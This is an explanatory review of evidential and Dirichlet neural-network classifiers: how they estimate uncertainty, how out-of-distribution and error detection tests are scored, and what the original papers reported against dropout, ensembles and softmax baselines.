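# How well evidential and Dirichlet networks detect unfamiliar inputs and their own mistakes

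## What Dirichlet networks output and what they are compared with

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. A Dirichlet network returns a probability distribution over those class probabilities in a single run, called a forward pass. Its designers intend the spread of that distribution to show how much the training data bear on the input, so that a user can set aside unfamiliar inputs and predictions that are likely to be wrong. Of the older ways to get such a signal, Monte Carlo dropout needs many forward passes, and deep ensembles need several separately trained networks.

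### Why a classifier can be confident about an unfamiliar input

Most classifiers end in a softmax. The network computes one number per class, the logit z_k, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities: p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, a difference of 2 gives the leading class a probability of 88%, and a difference of 10 gives it 99.995%. The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the input is, so a network for handwritten digits divides all the probability among the ten digits even when the input is a photograph of a cat.

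When a digit classifier is shown a picture of a cat, it would be sensible for it to split its probability evenly among the ten digits, but ordinary training doesn't reward this. Training adjusts the network on in-distribution (ID) inputs, which come from the same source as the training data. It doesn't specify what the network should output for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from another source or belong to classes absent from training. For a digit classifier, a cat is a far OOD input and a handwritten letter is a near one.

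Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that when almost any input is multiplied by a larger and larger factor, a ReLU network's softmax confidence in one class tends to 100%. ReLU networks are a very common type whose hidden units replace negative values with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As the factor grows, the scaled input eventually stays inside one region, where the gaps between logits grow in proportion to the factor. The theorem requires only that no two classes have the same linear part in that region, a condition that a normally trained network would hardly ever violate. Dividing all logits by a constant, a common fix for overconfidence, does not change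 the limit.

The proof does not cover images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. For images, the evidence comes from examples. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, rotated a handwritten 1 in steps and tested a small softmax network on it. The network classified it as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, with high probability for these wrong digits.

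### The Dirichlet output

A softmax output is a single list of K class probabilities. A Dirichlet distribution assigns a density to every possible list. It has K positive parameters α₁…α_K, called concentration parameters, and its density at a list π₁…π_K is proportional to π₁^(α₁−1) × … × π_K^(α_K−1). Its mean gives the predicted probability of each class, α_k/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of the α's. This sum, called the precision, controls how tightly the density gathers around the mean. If every α grows tenfold, the predicted probabilities stay the same, but the density gathers more tightly around them.

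With two classes, for example, the parameters (1, 1) and (100, 100) both predict 50/50. Under (1, 1), every split from 0/100 to 100/0 is equally likely, while under (100, 100), about 95% of the density lies between 43% and 57%. The output (100, 100) is therefore a confident prediction that the two classes are about equally likely, which is appropriate where their training examples overlap. The output (1, 1) is what one would want for an input about which the training data give no information. A softmax classifier returns 50/50 in both cases, and *Prior and Posterior Networks*, a survey by Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021), uses this ambiguity to motivate the approach.

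The two cases match a standard division. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data should not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data should. In a Dirichlet network the predicted class probabilities carry the first and the spread of the distribution carries the second. (Some authors reserve a third term, "distributional uncertainty", for what an OOD input causes. Others count it as a kind of epistemic uncertainty.)

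The α's can also be read as counts. If we start from a flat Dirichlet, with every α equal to 1, and observe N_k examples of each class k, Bayes' rule gives a Dirichlet with parameters 1 + N_k. Sensoy and colleagues call the part above 1 "evidence" and measure the lack of it by K/α₀, now called vacuity. In their example with ten classes, a network that assigns 40 units of evidence to the first class and none to the rest outputs (41, 1, …, 1). Then α₀ is 50, the predicted probability of the first class is 82%, and the vacuity is 0.2, compared with 1 when there is no evidence.

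Ulmer and colleagues trained a Dirichlet network, an ensemble of 50 networks and a dropout model with 50 predictions per input on the Iris dataset, which contains measurements of three species of flower. They then tested the models on a point where there were no data, roughly equidistant from the three species. The ensemble and the dropout model still favoured two of the species, while the Dirichlet network returned an almost flat density. Every method below is meant to behave like the Dirichlet network here, although this example is a single hand-picked point in a toy problem.

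### What fixes the precision

A classifier has no class counts for a new input, so it has to output numbers that serve as counts, and ordinary training does not determine them. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) shows why. If α_k = exp(z_k), where z_k is the logit for class k, and α₀ is the sum of the α_k, then the Dirichlet mean α_k/α₀ is exactly the softmax. Any softmax classifier can therefore be read as a Dirichlet network, but the usual loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the mean and leaves α₀ undetermined. The methods differ mainly in what they add to determine α₀.

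Evidential deep learning (EDL), introduced by Sensoy and colleagues, replaces the softmax layer with one that outputs non-negative evidence for each class, and adds 1 to each value to get the α's. Its loss is the squared error between the label and the class probabilities, averaged over the Dirichlet, plus a penalty that pushes evidence for wrong classes towards zero. The penalty is phased in over the first ten rounds of training. EDL trains without OOD examples, and its designers hope that learning from familiar inputs will be enough for it to output low evidence on unfamiliar ones. Ulmer and colleagues use the name for the whole family of methods, so its meaning can differ between papers.

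Malinin and Gales trained Prior Networks on OOD examples as well as ID ones. For an ID example, the target is a sharp Dirichlet at the correct class, with a precision that the user chooses. For an OOD example, the target is the flat Dirichlet. A later version, often labelled "reverse KL" or R-PriorNet, reverses the direction of the KL divergence between the network's output and the target. Later comparisons tend to use this version. One objection to this approach is that the right OOD examples are rarely available. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, add that no finite dataset can represent everything outside the training distribution, and that the α's can take any value on kinds of input missing from the training data.

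*Being Bayesian about Categorical Probability* (Joo, Chung and Seo, 2020) introduces Belief Matching, which changes only the loss. The method treats the label of a training image as one observation added to a prior Dirichlet, and trains the network to output the resulting distribution, so the target for an image labelled "cat" is no longer 100% cat. A weight λ sets the strength of the prior. For an image that occurs once in the training set, the ideal output is 1 + 1/λ for the correct class and 1 for every other class. The loss takes about as much computation as the softmax loss and, like EDL's, has no term for unfamiliar inputs.

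The Posterior Network of Charpentier and colleagues gets its evidence from a density model instead. An encoder compresses the input to a short vector. For each class, a normalizing flow (a model that learns how densely the training vectors fill each part of the space) gives a density at that vector. Multiplying the density by the number of training examples in the class gives the evidence, and adding 1 gives α_k. Since a density must integrate to 1, raising it around the training data lowers it elsewhere, so the network can learn to be uncertain about OOD inputs from ID data alone.

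Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, simplified this design to one density model, which sets the total evidence, and a separate linear layer, which sets the class proportions. They also proved, under mild assumptions, that the evidence falls to zero as almost any input is scaled up without limit, a counterpart to the theorem about ReLU networks. This result gives little assurance about inputs close to the data. The design has a known weakness there, because the encoder keeps only information that helps with the task. Charpentier and colleagues expect a network trained to classify shapes, for example, to miss a change of colour.

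The last method copies the spread of an ensemble's predictions. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (EnD²; Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) trains a set of ordinary networks, records the class probabilities that each one gives for every training input, and fits a single Dirichlet network to them. It tries to keep the disagreement between the networks as well as the average prediction, which is all that ordinary distillation keeps. Malinin and colleagues caution, though, that a Dirichlet may be too simple to represent this disagreement.

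Papers use different names for the same methods. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020), for example, calls EDL "EvNet" and EnD² "DDNet". The methods' losses differ less than their derivations suggest. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) proved that the losses of Belief Matching, both posterior networks and the reverse-KL Prior Network reduce to one objective, apart from the Prior Network's extra term for OOD data. The training data and the source of the evidence therefore distinguish these methods better than the loss does.

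### The rivals and what they cost

The baseline that needs the least computation is a softmax classifier, with the probability of its top class as the confidence score. It takes one training run and one forward pass per input. There is no reason to use a Dirichlet network that cannot beat this baseline, since most people already have a classifier that provides the score without extra training.

Monte Carlo dropout, which Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani introduced in 2016, also trains one network. At prediction time it runs the network repeatedly, switching off a different random set of units each time, and uses the spread of the answers as the measure of uncertainty. A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points and runs them all. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Alexander Pritzel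 and Charles Blundell proposed it as a non-Bayesian way to estimate uncertainty.

Both can, in principle, draw the same distinction as a Dirichlet. On an ambiguous input, all members of an ensemble should return the same even split. On an unfamiliar input, they should return different answers, because the training data did not force them to agree. This disagreement is not guaranteed, however. Malinin and Gales point out that it is hard to ensure that the members of an ensemble of large networks disagree on inputs far from the training data, and in the Iris example the members did not disagree very much.

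The table sets out what each method requires, with M for the number of ensemble members or dropout passes.

| Method | OOD examples in training | Density model | Networks to train | Passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDL | no | no | 1 | 1 |
| Prior Network | yes | no | 1 | 1 |
| Belief Matching | no | no | 1 | 1 |
| Posterior Network | no | one per class | 1 | 1 |
| Natural Posterior Network | no | one | 1 | 1 |
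| EnD² | no | no | M, then 1 more | 1 |
| Softmax confidence | no | no | 1 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | no | no | 1 | M |
| Deep ensemble | no | no | M | M |

For the Natural Posterior Network paper, Charpentier and colleagues measured the prediction times of several of these methods on batches of 4,096 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A Prior Network and an EnD² network each took 62 milliseconds per batch, the Natural Posterior Network took 76, and the Posterior Network took 89. The Posterior Network's time rises with the number of classes. Dropout took 408 milliseconds and the ensemble 362, with five passes each. These figures exclude training, where EnD² takes more computation than the ensemble it imitates and a Prior Network requires the extra work of finding OOD data. Dirichlet networks can also be combined into an ensemble, but this removes the time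 saving, as an ensemble of Natural Posterior Networks took 370 milliseconds.

Dirichlet networks are faster than dropout and ensembles, as expected, because they need one pass instead of several. Their detection performance is harder to establish. Shen and colleagues doubt that a single network can measure epistemic uncertainty faithfully because, unlike an ensemble, it does not sample the variation among the networks that the same data could have produced. A method might still rank inputs usefully without measuring this uncertainty faithfully. Detection tests can show whether a Dirichlet network picks out unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions as well as dropout and ensembles do, and whether it improves on plain softmax confidence by enough to justify the change.

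## How a detection test is run and scored

Most detection tests follow the procedure in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). The tester trains a classifier on ID data and chooses an uncertainty score, a formula that turns the network's output into one number. The tester then computes this number for held-out ID inputs that should not be flagged and for the cases that should be, and measures how well it separates the two groups.

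When the task is to detect the model's own errors, the two groups are the right and wrong predictions on the ID test set. For OOD detection, the second group has to come from outside that test set. Malinin and Gales compared 15,000 handwritten digits from MNIST with 15,000 handwritten characters from Omniglot. Tables of measurements rarely have such an obvious counterpart, so Kopetzki and colleagues removed whole classes from a dataset of motor-current readings before training and used two of them as OOD inputs. A Prior Network also trains on OOD data, so the test needs a different OOD source. For theirs, Kopetzki and colleagues used photographs from CIFAR-100 as the OOD data in training and street-view images of house numbers from SVHN in the test.

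An OOD test treats ID inputs that the classifier gets wrong as inputs that should pass, so a score that flags them is penalized, even though a user would want to know about them. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, propose removing these misclassified inputs from tests on new classes. They also object that an OOD label is a poor proxy for a wrong prediction, since a classifier may correctly classify a slightly unusual picture of a known class.

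Most of the metrics below depend only on the order of the scores. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier gave random noise an average top probability of 91%, which sounds hopeless, but real digits usually got even higher values, and the AUROC was 90%. For the same reason, precision and vacuity give identical results as long as K is the same for every input. (Unequal class counts can inflate the result, as McNamara shows in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning* (2026).)

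### The uncertainty scores

Nearly all published tests use one or more of six scores. In the formulas, p_k = α_k/α₀ is the predicted probability of class k, and ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function Γ.

- Maximum probability is the largest p_k. It measures total uncertainty, aleatoric and epistemic together, and a low value means high uncertainty.
- Predictive entropy is −Σ p_k ln p_k. It also measures total uncertainty, but it takes in all the classes and not only the top one.
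- Mutual information is the predictive entropy minus the expected entropy, Σ p_k [ψ(α₀ + 1) − ψ(α_k + 1)]. The expected entropy is the average entropy of the class probabilities that the Dirichlet allows, and it stands for aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder is meant to be epistemic.
- Differential entropy is ln B(α) + (α₀ − K)ψ(α₀) − Σ (α_k − 1)ψ(α_k), where B(α) is the product of the Γ(α_k) divided by Γ(α₀). It measures how widely the density spreads, and it is highest for the flat Dirichlet. Malinin and Gales use it for epistemic uncertainty, but note that it picks up some aleatoric uncertainty as well.
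- Precision is α₀. It tracks epistemic uncertainty, and a low value means high uncertainty.
- Vacuity is K/α₀, as Sensoy and colleagues define it. The survey by Ulmer and colleagues prints the formula with α_k + 1 in place of α_k. If the α's already include the added 1, that version gives 0.5 instead of 1 when there is no evidence.

Three possible outputs of a network with three classes show how the scores differ. The output (1, 1, 1) contains no evidence. The output (10, 10, 10) contains a lot of evidence spread evenly across the classes, as for a familiar but ambiguous input. The output (28, 1, 1) contains the same amount of evidence, all of it for one class. Entropies and mutual information are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

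| Output | Maximum probability | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Differential entropy | Precision | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.33 | 1.099 | 0.265 | −0.69 | 3 | 1 |
| (10, 10, 10) | 0.33 | 1.099 | 0.033 | −2.27 | 30 | 0.1 |
| (28, 1, 1) | 0.93 | 0.291 | 0.028 | −4.80 | 30 | 0.1 |

The mutual information of (1, 1, 1) is easy to check by hand. For whole numbers, ψ(α₀ + 1) − ψ(α_k + 1) is the sum of the fractions from 1/(α_k + 1) to 1/α₀, here 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.833. Subtracting this from ln 3 = 1.099 leaves 0.265. The formula therefore counts about three quarters of the total uncertainty as aleatoric, even though the network has no evidence. Ulmer and colleagues report a similar criticism, that when a model's epistemic uncertainty is high, its estimate of the noise in the data is also uncertain, so the split may not be accurate.

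Maximum probability and predictive entropy are the same for Dirichlet parameters (1, 1, 1) and (10, 10, 10), which makes them a poor fit for OOD detection. Vacuity, mutual information and differential entropy differ between the two.

Vacuity, in turn, can't separate (10, 10, 10) from (28, 1, 1). If the predicted probabilities are accurate, the top class is wrong two times in three for (10, 10, 10) and one time in fifteen for (28, 1, 1), so a score that gives both the same value misses most of what error detection requires. Mutual information barely distinguishes them either. The natural choice is therefore to use maximum probability to detect errors and a measure of spread to detect OOD inputs.

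Malinin and Gales's experiments mostly bear this out. When their Prior Network had to find its own errors on CIFAR-10, maximum probability gave an AUPR of 52.7% and differential entropy 45.5%. The two scores were almost equally good at telling CIFAR-10 from SVHN, with AUROCs of 98.1% and 98.5%, presumably because few CIFAR-10 images are ambiguous. Malinin and Gales then made MNIST ambiguous by adding strong noise in both training and testing. When the task was to tell MNIST from Omniglot, the noise lowered the AUROC of a plain softmax network's entropy from 98.8% to 58.4%. The Prior Network's differential entropy still reached 99.8%, but its mutual information fell to 22.3%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Evidently, two scores meant for the same kind of uncertainty can perform very differently, so a result for "the Dirichlet network" is hard to interpret without knowing which score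 was used.

The methods that Dirichlet networks are compared with have fewer scores. A softmax classifier has only maximum probability and entropy. An ensemble has no α's, but it also has mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. This is 0.368 nats if two members predict 90/10 and 10/90, and zero if both predict 50/50. Monte Carlo dropout uses the same calculation, with passes in place of members. Comparing a Dirichlet network's vacuity with a softmax network's maximum probability changes both the training and the score. Reporting maximum probability for every method, alongside its other scores, helps separate their effects.

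### AUROC and the false-positive rate

Suppose a test has four ID inputs with vacuities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.50, and two OOD inputs with vacuities of 0.40 and 0.80. The OOD inputs are the positives, the cases to detect, and the ID inputs are the negatives. A user sets a vacuity threshold and flags every input at or above it. Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of positives flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of negatives flagged. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate for every threshold, and AUROC is the area under it.

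Counting pairs gives the same AUROC. There are 2 × 4 = 8 ways to pair an OOD input with an ID input. The OOD input at 0.80 has the higher vacuity in all four of its pairs, and the one at 0.40 has the higher vacuity in three of its four, the exception being its pair with the ID input at 0.50. Seven of the eight pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 87.5%. A tie would count as half. If the ID inputs become the positives and the order of the scores is reversed, the same seven pairs are still in the right order, so the AUROC doesn't change.

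AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. The false-positive rate at 95% recall, often written FPR95, uses only the threshold that catches 95% of the positives, and a lower rate is better. In the small sample, this means catching both OOD inputs, so the threshold has to drop to 0.40. That threshold also flags one of the four ID inputs, which gives an FPR95 of 25%.

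Unlike AUROC, FPR95 depends on which class counts as positive. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) treats ID inputs as positives, so its false-positive rate is the share of OOD inputs accepted when 95% of ID inputs are accepted. In the sample, accepting all four ID inputs would also mean accepting one of the two OOD inputs, a rate of 50%. The choice between AUROC and FPR95 can also change which network ranks best. *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (2022) compared pretrained image classifiers by their softmax confidence and found one network best by AUROC and AUPR, and another best by FPR95.

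### AUPR and the share of positives

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. Precision here is the share of flagged inputs that are truly positive, and is unrelated to α₀. A common way to compute the area under the curve (AUPR) is to go down the list from the highest score and average the precision at each positive. In the sample, the OOD input at 0.80 comes first, so the precision there is 1/1. The OOD input at 0.40 comes third, after one ID input, so the precision there is 2/3. The AUPR is the average of the two, 83%.

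If the test contains ten times as many ID inputs, with ten at each of the four vacuity values, the network is no worse at detection, and AUROC and FPR95 do not change. But ten ID inputs now rank between the two OOD inputs, so the precision at the OOD input with lower vacuity drops to 2/12 and the AUPR falls from 83% to 58%. AUPR also changes when the positive class is swapped. With the original six inputs and ID as positive, the precisions are 1, 1, 1 and 4/5, which gives an AUPR of 95%.

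The effect is just as large in real tests. On CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and Gimpel's softmax baseline had an AUPR of 100% (after rounding) with correct predictions as positives and 43% with errors as positives. The AUROC was 93% either way. Chance level for AUPR is the share of positives, which was 95% for correct predictions and 5% for errors, so 43% is a strong result. On the harder CIFAR-100, the AUROC was lower, at 87%, but the AUPR for errors was higher, at 62%, because the classifier made errors on 21% of the images instead of 5%, which left more positives to find. Malinin and colleagues see the same problem when they compare models on one dataset. Differences in AUPR tend to be about as large as differences in accuracy, so it is hard to tell whether a higher AUPR reflects better detection or more errors.

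Even the lowest possible AUPR depends on the share of positive cases, π. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012) proved in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* that no ranking can score below 1 + (1 − π) ln(1 − π)/π. This minimum is about 0.5% when 1% of the cases are positive and 31% when half of them are. An AUPR of 31% in a balanced test therefore means that the ranking put every negative case ahead of every positive one.

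This floor helps to interpret a result from Kopetzki and colleagues. They used differential entropy to tell EDL's right predictions from its wrong ones on CIFAR-10, and the AUPR dropped from 97.9% to 10.2% when they altered the images to fool the classifier. Correct predictions must have been the positive class, although the paper labels them 0 and wrong predictions 1. Accuracy on the altered images was 11.5%, so if errors had been the positives, they would have made up 88.5% of the cases and the AUPR could not have been below 72%. With correct predictions as positives, the chance level fell from 89.8% to 11.5%. Most of the 88-point drop therefore comes from the fall in accuracy, although the score also stopped separating right predictions from wrong ones, since 10.2% is slightly below chance.

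Kopetzki and colleagues chose AUPR because their classes were unbalanced, which is the usual reason for choosing it. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that this is a bad reason. They proved that correcting one misordered pair of neighbours in the ranking raises AUROC by the same amount wherever the pair is, but raises AUPR more when the pair is near the top. The choice between the two should therefore depend on which mistakes matter most. AUPR suits a user who can check only the few most suspicious cases. It is less suitable when missing a case is the worst mistake, because the low end of the ranking then matters most and AUPR gives it the least weight. For comparing methods with no particular use in mind, AUROC seems the better default. An AUPR can be interpreted only alongside the share of positives and the name of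 the positive class.

### Risk and coverage

Even with AUROC, error detection results are hard to compare between classifiers, because each classifier makes different errors. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a method that lowers accuracy may improve its AUROC by adding errors that are easy to detect.

The alternative is to score the classifier and its uncertainty together, as in selective classification, where the user accepts the most confident predictions and rejects the rest. Coverage is the share of inputs accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among them. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. A random uncertainty score has an AURC equal to the classifier's error rate, according to *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023). A perfect one, which ranks every error below every correct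 prediction, has an AURC of about r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r) for an error rate r, according to *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018). If a classifier is wrong 10% of the time, a useful uncertainty score therefore has an AURC between 0.5% and 10%.

Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main metric for failure detection. Two years later, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), which Jaeger co-wrote, argued against it because it depends too heavily on a few confident errors. For example, if a model makes ten predictions and its only error is the most confident one, the selective risk is 1/1, then 1/2, and so on down to 1/10, and the average of these, the AURC, is 29%. If the error is the second most confident prediction instead, the AURC falls to 19%. Moving the error from ninth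 place to tenth lowers the AURC by only one percentage point.

Their replacement, AUGRC, divides the accepted errors by the number of all inputs instead of the accepted ones. Each step down the ranking then counts equally, one point in this example. In a comparison of 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of them. On CIFAR-10, AURC rated the entropy from Monte Carlo dropout above another score that had higher accuracy and a better ranking of errors. A few confident "errors" caused this, on images that turned out to be ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

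AUGRC can also be calculated from two more familiar numbers, accuracy (a) and the AUROC for errors (A), as (1 − A) × a × (1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2. For example, a classifier with 95% accuracy and an AUROC of 90% has an AUGRC of 0.6%, while one with 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 93% has an AUGRC of 1.1%. The second has the higher AUROC but lets through nearly twice as many errors on average. Studies from before 2024 don't report AUGRC, but readers can calculate it for any that give both numbers.

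## What the authors of each method reported

Each paper that introduced a Dirichlet network compared it with other methods, and the new method usually performed better. The comparisons date from 2018 to 2026, and the early ones use image networks that are small by current standards. Each method's designers chose the datasets and metrics and tuned the methods they compared it with, so their results show how well it performs under favourable conditions.

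### EDL and the first Prior Networks

In 2018, Sensoy and colleagues trained LeNet, a small image network from the 1990s, on MNIST digits and tested it on notMNIST, a set of images of letters. They compared EDL with a softmax network, Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble and three Bayesian neural networks, which learn a distribution over their own weights. For a harder test, they trained on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and used the other five as OOD inputs.

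The paper plots its results as curves and gives no AUROC. Each method's curve shows the share of OOD images with a predictive entropy below each value. With ten classes, the maximum entropy is ln 10, about 2.30, which means the method gives every class the same probability. A good method gives few OOD images a low entropy, so its curve stays near zero until the right-hand edge. EDL came closest to this on both tests.

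However, the curves include only OOD images, so a method that is less confident about all images, familiar or not, scores better even if it is no better at telling them apart. Another plot is somewhat reassuring because EDL's accuracy on familiar images rises to 100% as it rejects more of its uncertain predictions, but it doesn't show how well entropy separated familiar images from OOD ones. The ensemble may also have been weak. Its accuracy on the five CIFAR-10 classes was 79%, compared with 84% for dropout and 83% for EDL, and the paper doesn't give the ensemble's size.

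In the same year, Malinin and Gales tested the Prior Network on many more pairs of datasets and reported AUROC and AUPR. They compared it with a softmax network and Monte Carlo dropout, but not with a deep ensemble. The table gives each method's AUROC using the uncertainty score that worked best for it. Semeion contains handwritten digits, LSUN photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and churches, and TinyImageNet small photographs of objects.

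| Trained on | OOD test data | Softmax | Dropout | Prior Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Omniglot | 98.8% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| MNIST | Semeion | 92.9% | 95.4% | 99.7% |
| SVHN | LSUN | 93.4% | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 90.8% | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 91.4% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 88.7% | 89.2% | 94.6% |

The Prior Network scored best in every row of the table, but unlike the other methods, it had also trained on OOD images. The CIFAR-10 network used CIFAR-100 for these images, a similar dataset with a hundred other classes, and the SVHN network used CIFAR-10. For MNIST, Malinin and Gales generated artificial images meant to lie just outside the range of real digits. The table therefore can't separate the effect of the Dirichlet output from the effect of the extra data. A softmax network trained to give every class equal probability on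 the same OOD images would have shown how much of the gain came from the Dirichlet, but the comparison doesn't include one.

Another problem with the Semeion row is that a user might well want the classifier to read these digits rather than reject them, since they differ from MNIST digits mainly in lacking a blank margin.

Dropout's results depended on the uncertainty score used. For distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from SVHN images, entropy had an AUROC of 90.6%, while mutual information had 83.7%.

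### Reverse-KL Prior Networks and the first ensemble numbers

In *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2019) identified a flaw in the loss they had proposed a year earlier. Suppose there are three classes, and half of the images of a certain kind are labeled as the first class and half as the second. The target Dirichlet parameters for these images are (101, 1, 1) and (1, 101, 1). Averaged over both labels, the original loss has a target density with peaks at two corners of the simplex. The network can output only one Dirichlet, so it spreads the density over both corners, which lowers the precision. The output for an ambiguous but familiar image then resembles the output for an unfamiliar one.

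Reversing the KL divergence makes the ideal output the average of the two targets, (51, 51, 1), which is a confident prediction of an even split between two classes. The change also repaired the accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the original loss led to errors on 14.7% of images and the reversed loss on 7.5%, against 8.0% for a softmax network and 6.6% for an ensemble of five. (The 2018 network had kept its error rate down to 8.5% with the help of an added cross-entropy loss.)

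This time the OOD tests included the ensemble but not dropout or plain softmax. The Prior Networks again trained on OOD data, which was CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 network and TinyImageNet for the CIFAR-100 network. All the AUROCs below use mutual information.

| Trained on | OOD test data | Ensemble of five | Reverse-KL Prior Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 89.5% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 93.2% | 95.7% |
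| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 90.3% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 78.9% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 85.6% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 76.5% | 57.8% |

The last row is the most informative. CIFAR-10 is a near OOD set for a CIFAR-100 classifier, and the Prior Network did little better than chance on it, while the ensemble scored 19 points higher. Malinin and Gales attribute the Prior Network's result to a classifier that hadn't learned the familiar classes well (it was wrong on 28% of CIFAR-100 images) and to an unsuitable choice of OOD training data. Both explanations are plausible, but a user who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs will look like can't be sure of choosing better training data.

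Using mutual information for every method may also have put the ensemble at a disadvantage. In later papers, ensembles tended to detect SVHN images better with total uncertainty than with mutual information, but this comparison does not include results for total uncertainty.

### Posterior Networks

In the Posterior Network paper, Charpentier and colleagues compared their method with Prior Networks, which they trained on random noise instead of real OOD images. They also compared it with dropout using ten passes, an ensemble of ten networks, and EnD², but not with EDL or a plain softmax network. They measured AUPR with ID inputs as the positive class.

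The largest gains came on tables of measurements. The Segment dataset describes patches of outdoor images, and Charpentier and colleagues left its "sky" class out of training and used it as OOD data. Scoring inputs by the precision of its Dirichlet distribution, the Posterior Network reached an AUPR of 98.1%, against 58.1% for the ensemble. On the motor-current readings, with two classes left out, the Posterior Network reached 88.7% and the ensemble 50.6%.

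They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. On the motor data, the AUPR fell from 88.7% to 31.2% without the density model, but only to 82.6% when ordinary cross-entropy replaced the Dirichlet loss. Adding a density model to an already trained classifier gave 71.8%. This suggests that measuring how close an input lies to the training data helps much more than the Dirichlet loss does.

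The ensemble did much better against the Posterior Network on images than on measurement data, although its image results are in the appendix and not in the main tables for MNIST and CIFAR-10. For MNIST digits against KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, the ensemble had an AUPR of 97.1% and the Posterior Network 95.8% when maximum probability was the score. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, with the larger of the two image networks tested, the ensemble led by 80.1% to 76.0%. The two were nearly level, at 75.1% and 75.6%, when the ensemble was scored by variance and the Posterior Network by precision. Charpentier and colleagues describe their OOD detection as state of the art, which their results support better on measurement data than on images.

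In another test, they deliberately did not rescale the pixels of the OOD images, which therefore had values up to 255 instead of 1. The Posterior Network detected these images perfectly with a small convolutional network, while EnD² and the reverse-KL Prior Network had AUPRs of 17.8%. With 12,000 ID images and 26,032 OOD images, chance level was 32%, and the minimum possible AUPR, by the formula of Boyd and colleagues, was 17.76%. Practically every unscaled image therefore got a more confident prediction than every normal one, as one would expect from the theorem of Hein and colleagues about scaled-up inputs. A simple check of the pixel range would catch the same images.

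The group compared its simplified method, the Natural Posterior Network, with dropout and an ensemble (five passes each), EnD², the Posterior Network and a reverse-KL Prior Network. It again left out EDL and plain softmax. The next table gives the AUPRs of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN and CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs. "Total" means the entropy of the prediction. For Dirichlet networks, "epistemic" means the predicted evidence, while for dropout and the ensemble it means a measure of disagreement.

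| Method | SVHN, total | SVHN, epistemic | CelebA, total | CelebA, epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 80.6% | 73.1% | 71.8% | 71.0% |
| Ensemble of five | 85.3% | 82.5% | 76.2% | 74.2% |
| EnD² | 86.5% | 81.8% | 75.5% | 75.9% |
| Posterior Network | 82.4% | 79.2% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| Natural Posterior Network | 82.3% | 77.8% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| Ensemble of Natural Posterior Networks | 85.7% | 83.2% | 79.0% | 82.1% |
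| Reverse-KL Prior Network | 99.9% | 99.9% | 67.7% | 59.6% |

The Prior Network's row shows how much its training data matter. It was trained on SVHN images and detected them almost perfectly, but it was the worst of the seven at detecting faces, which weren't in its training data.

A single Natural Posterior Network detected SVHN images less well than the ensemble of ordinary networks, but it detected images of faces about as well or slightly better. An ensemble of Natural Posterior Networks beat the ordinary ensemble in all four columns, though by less than a point on SVHN. EnD² looks strong here for a single-pass method, but its accuracy was only 84%, compared with 88% for the Natural Posterior Network and 90% for the ensemble.

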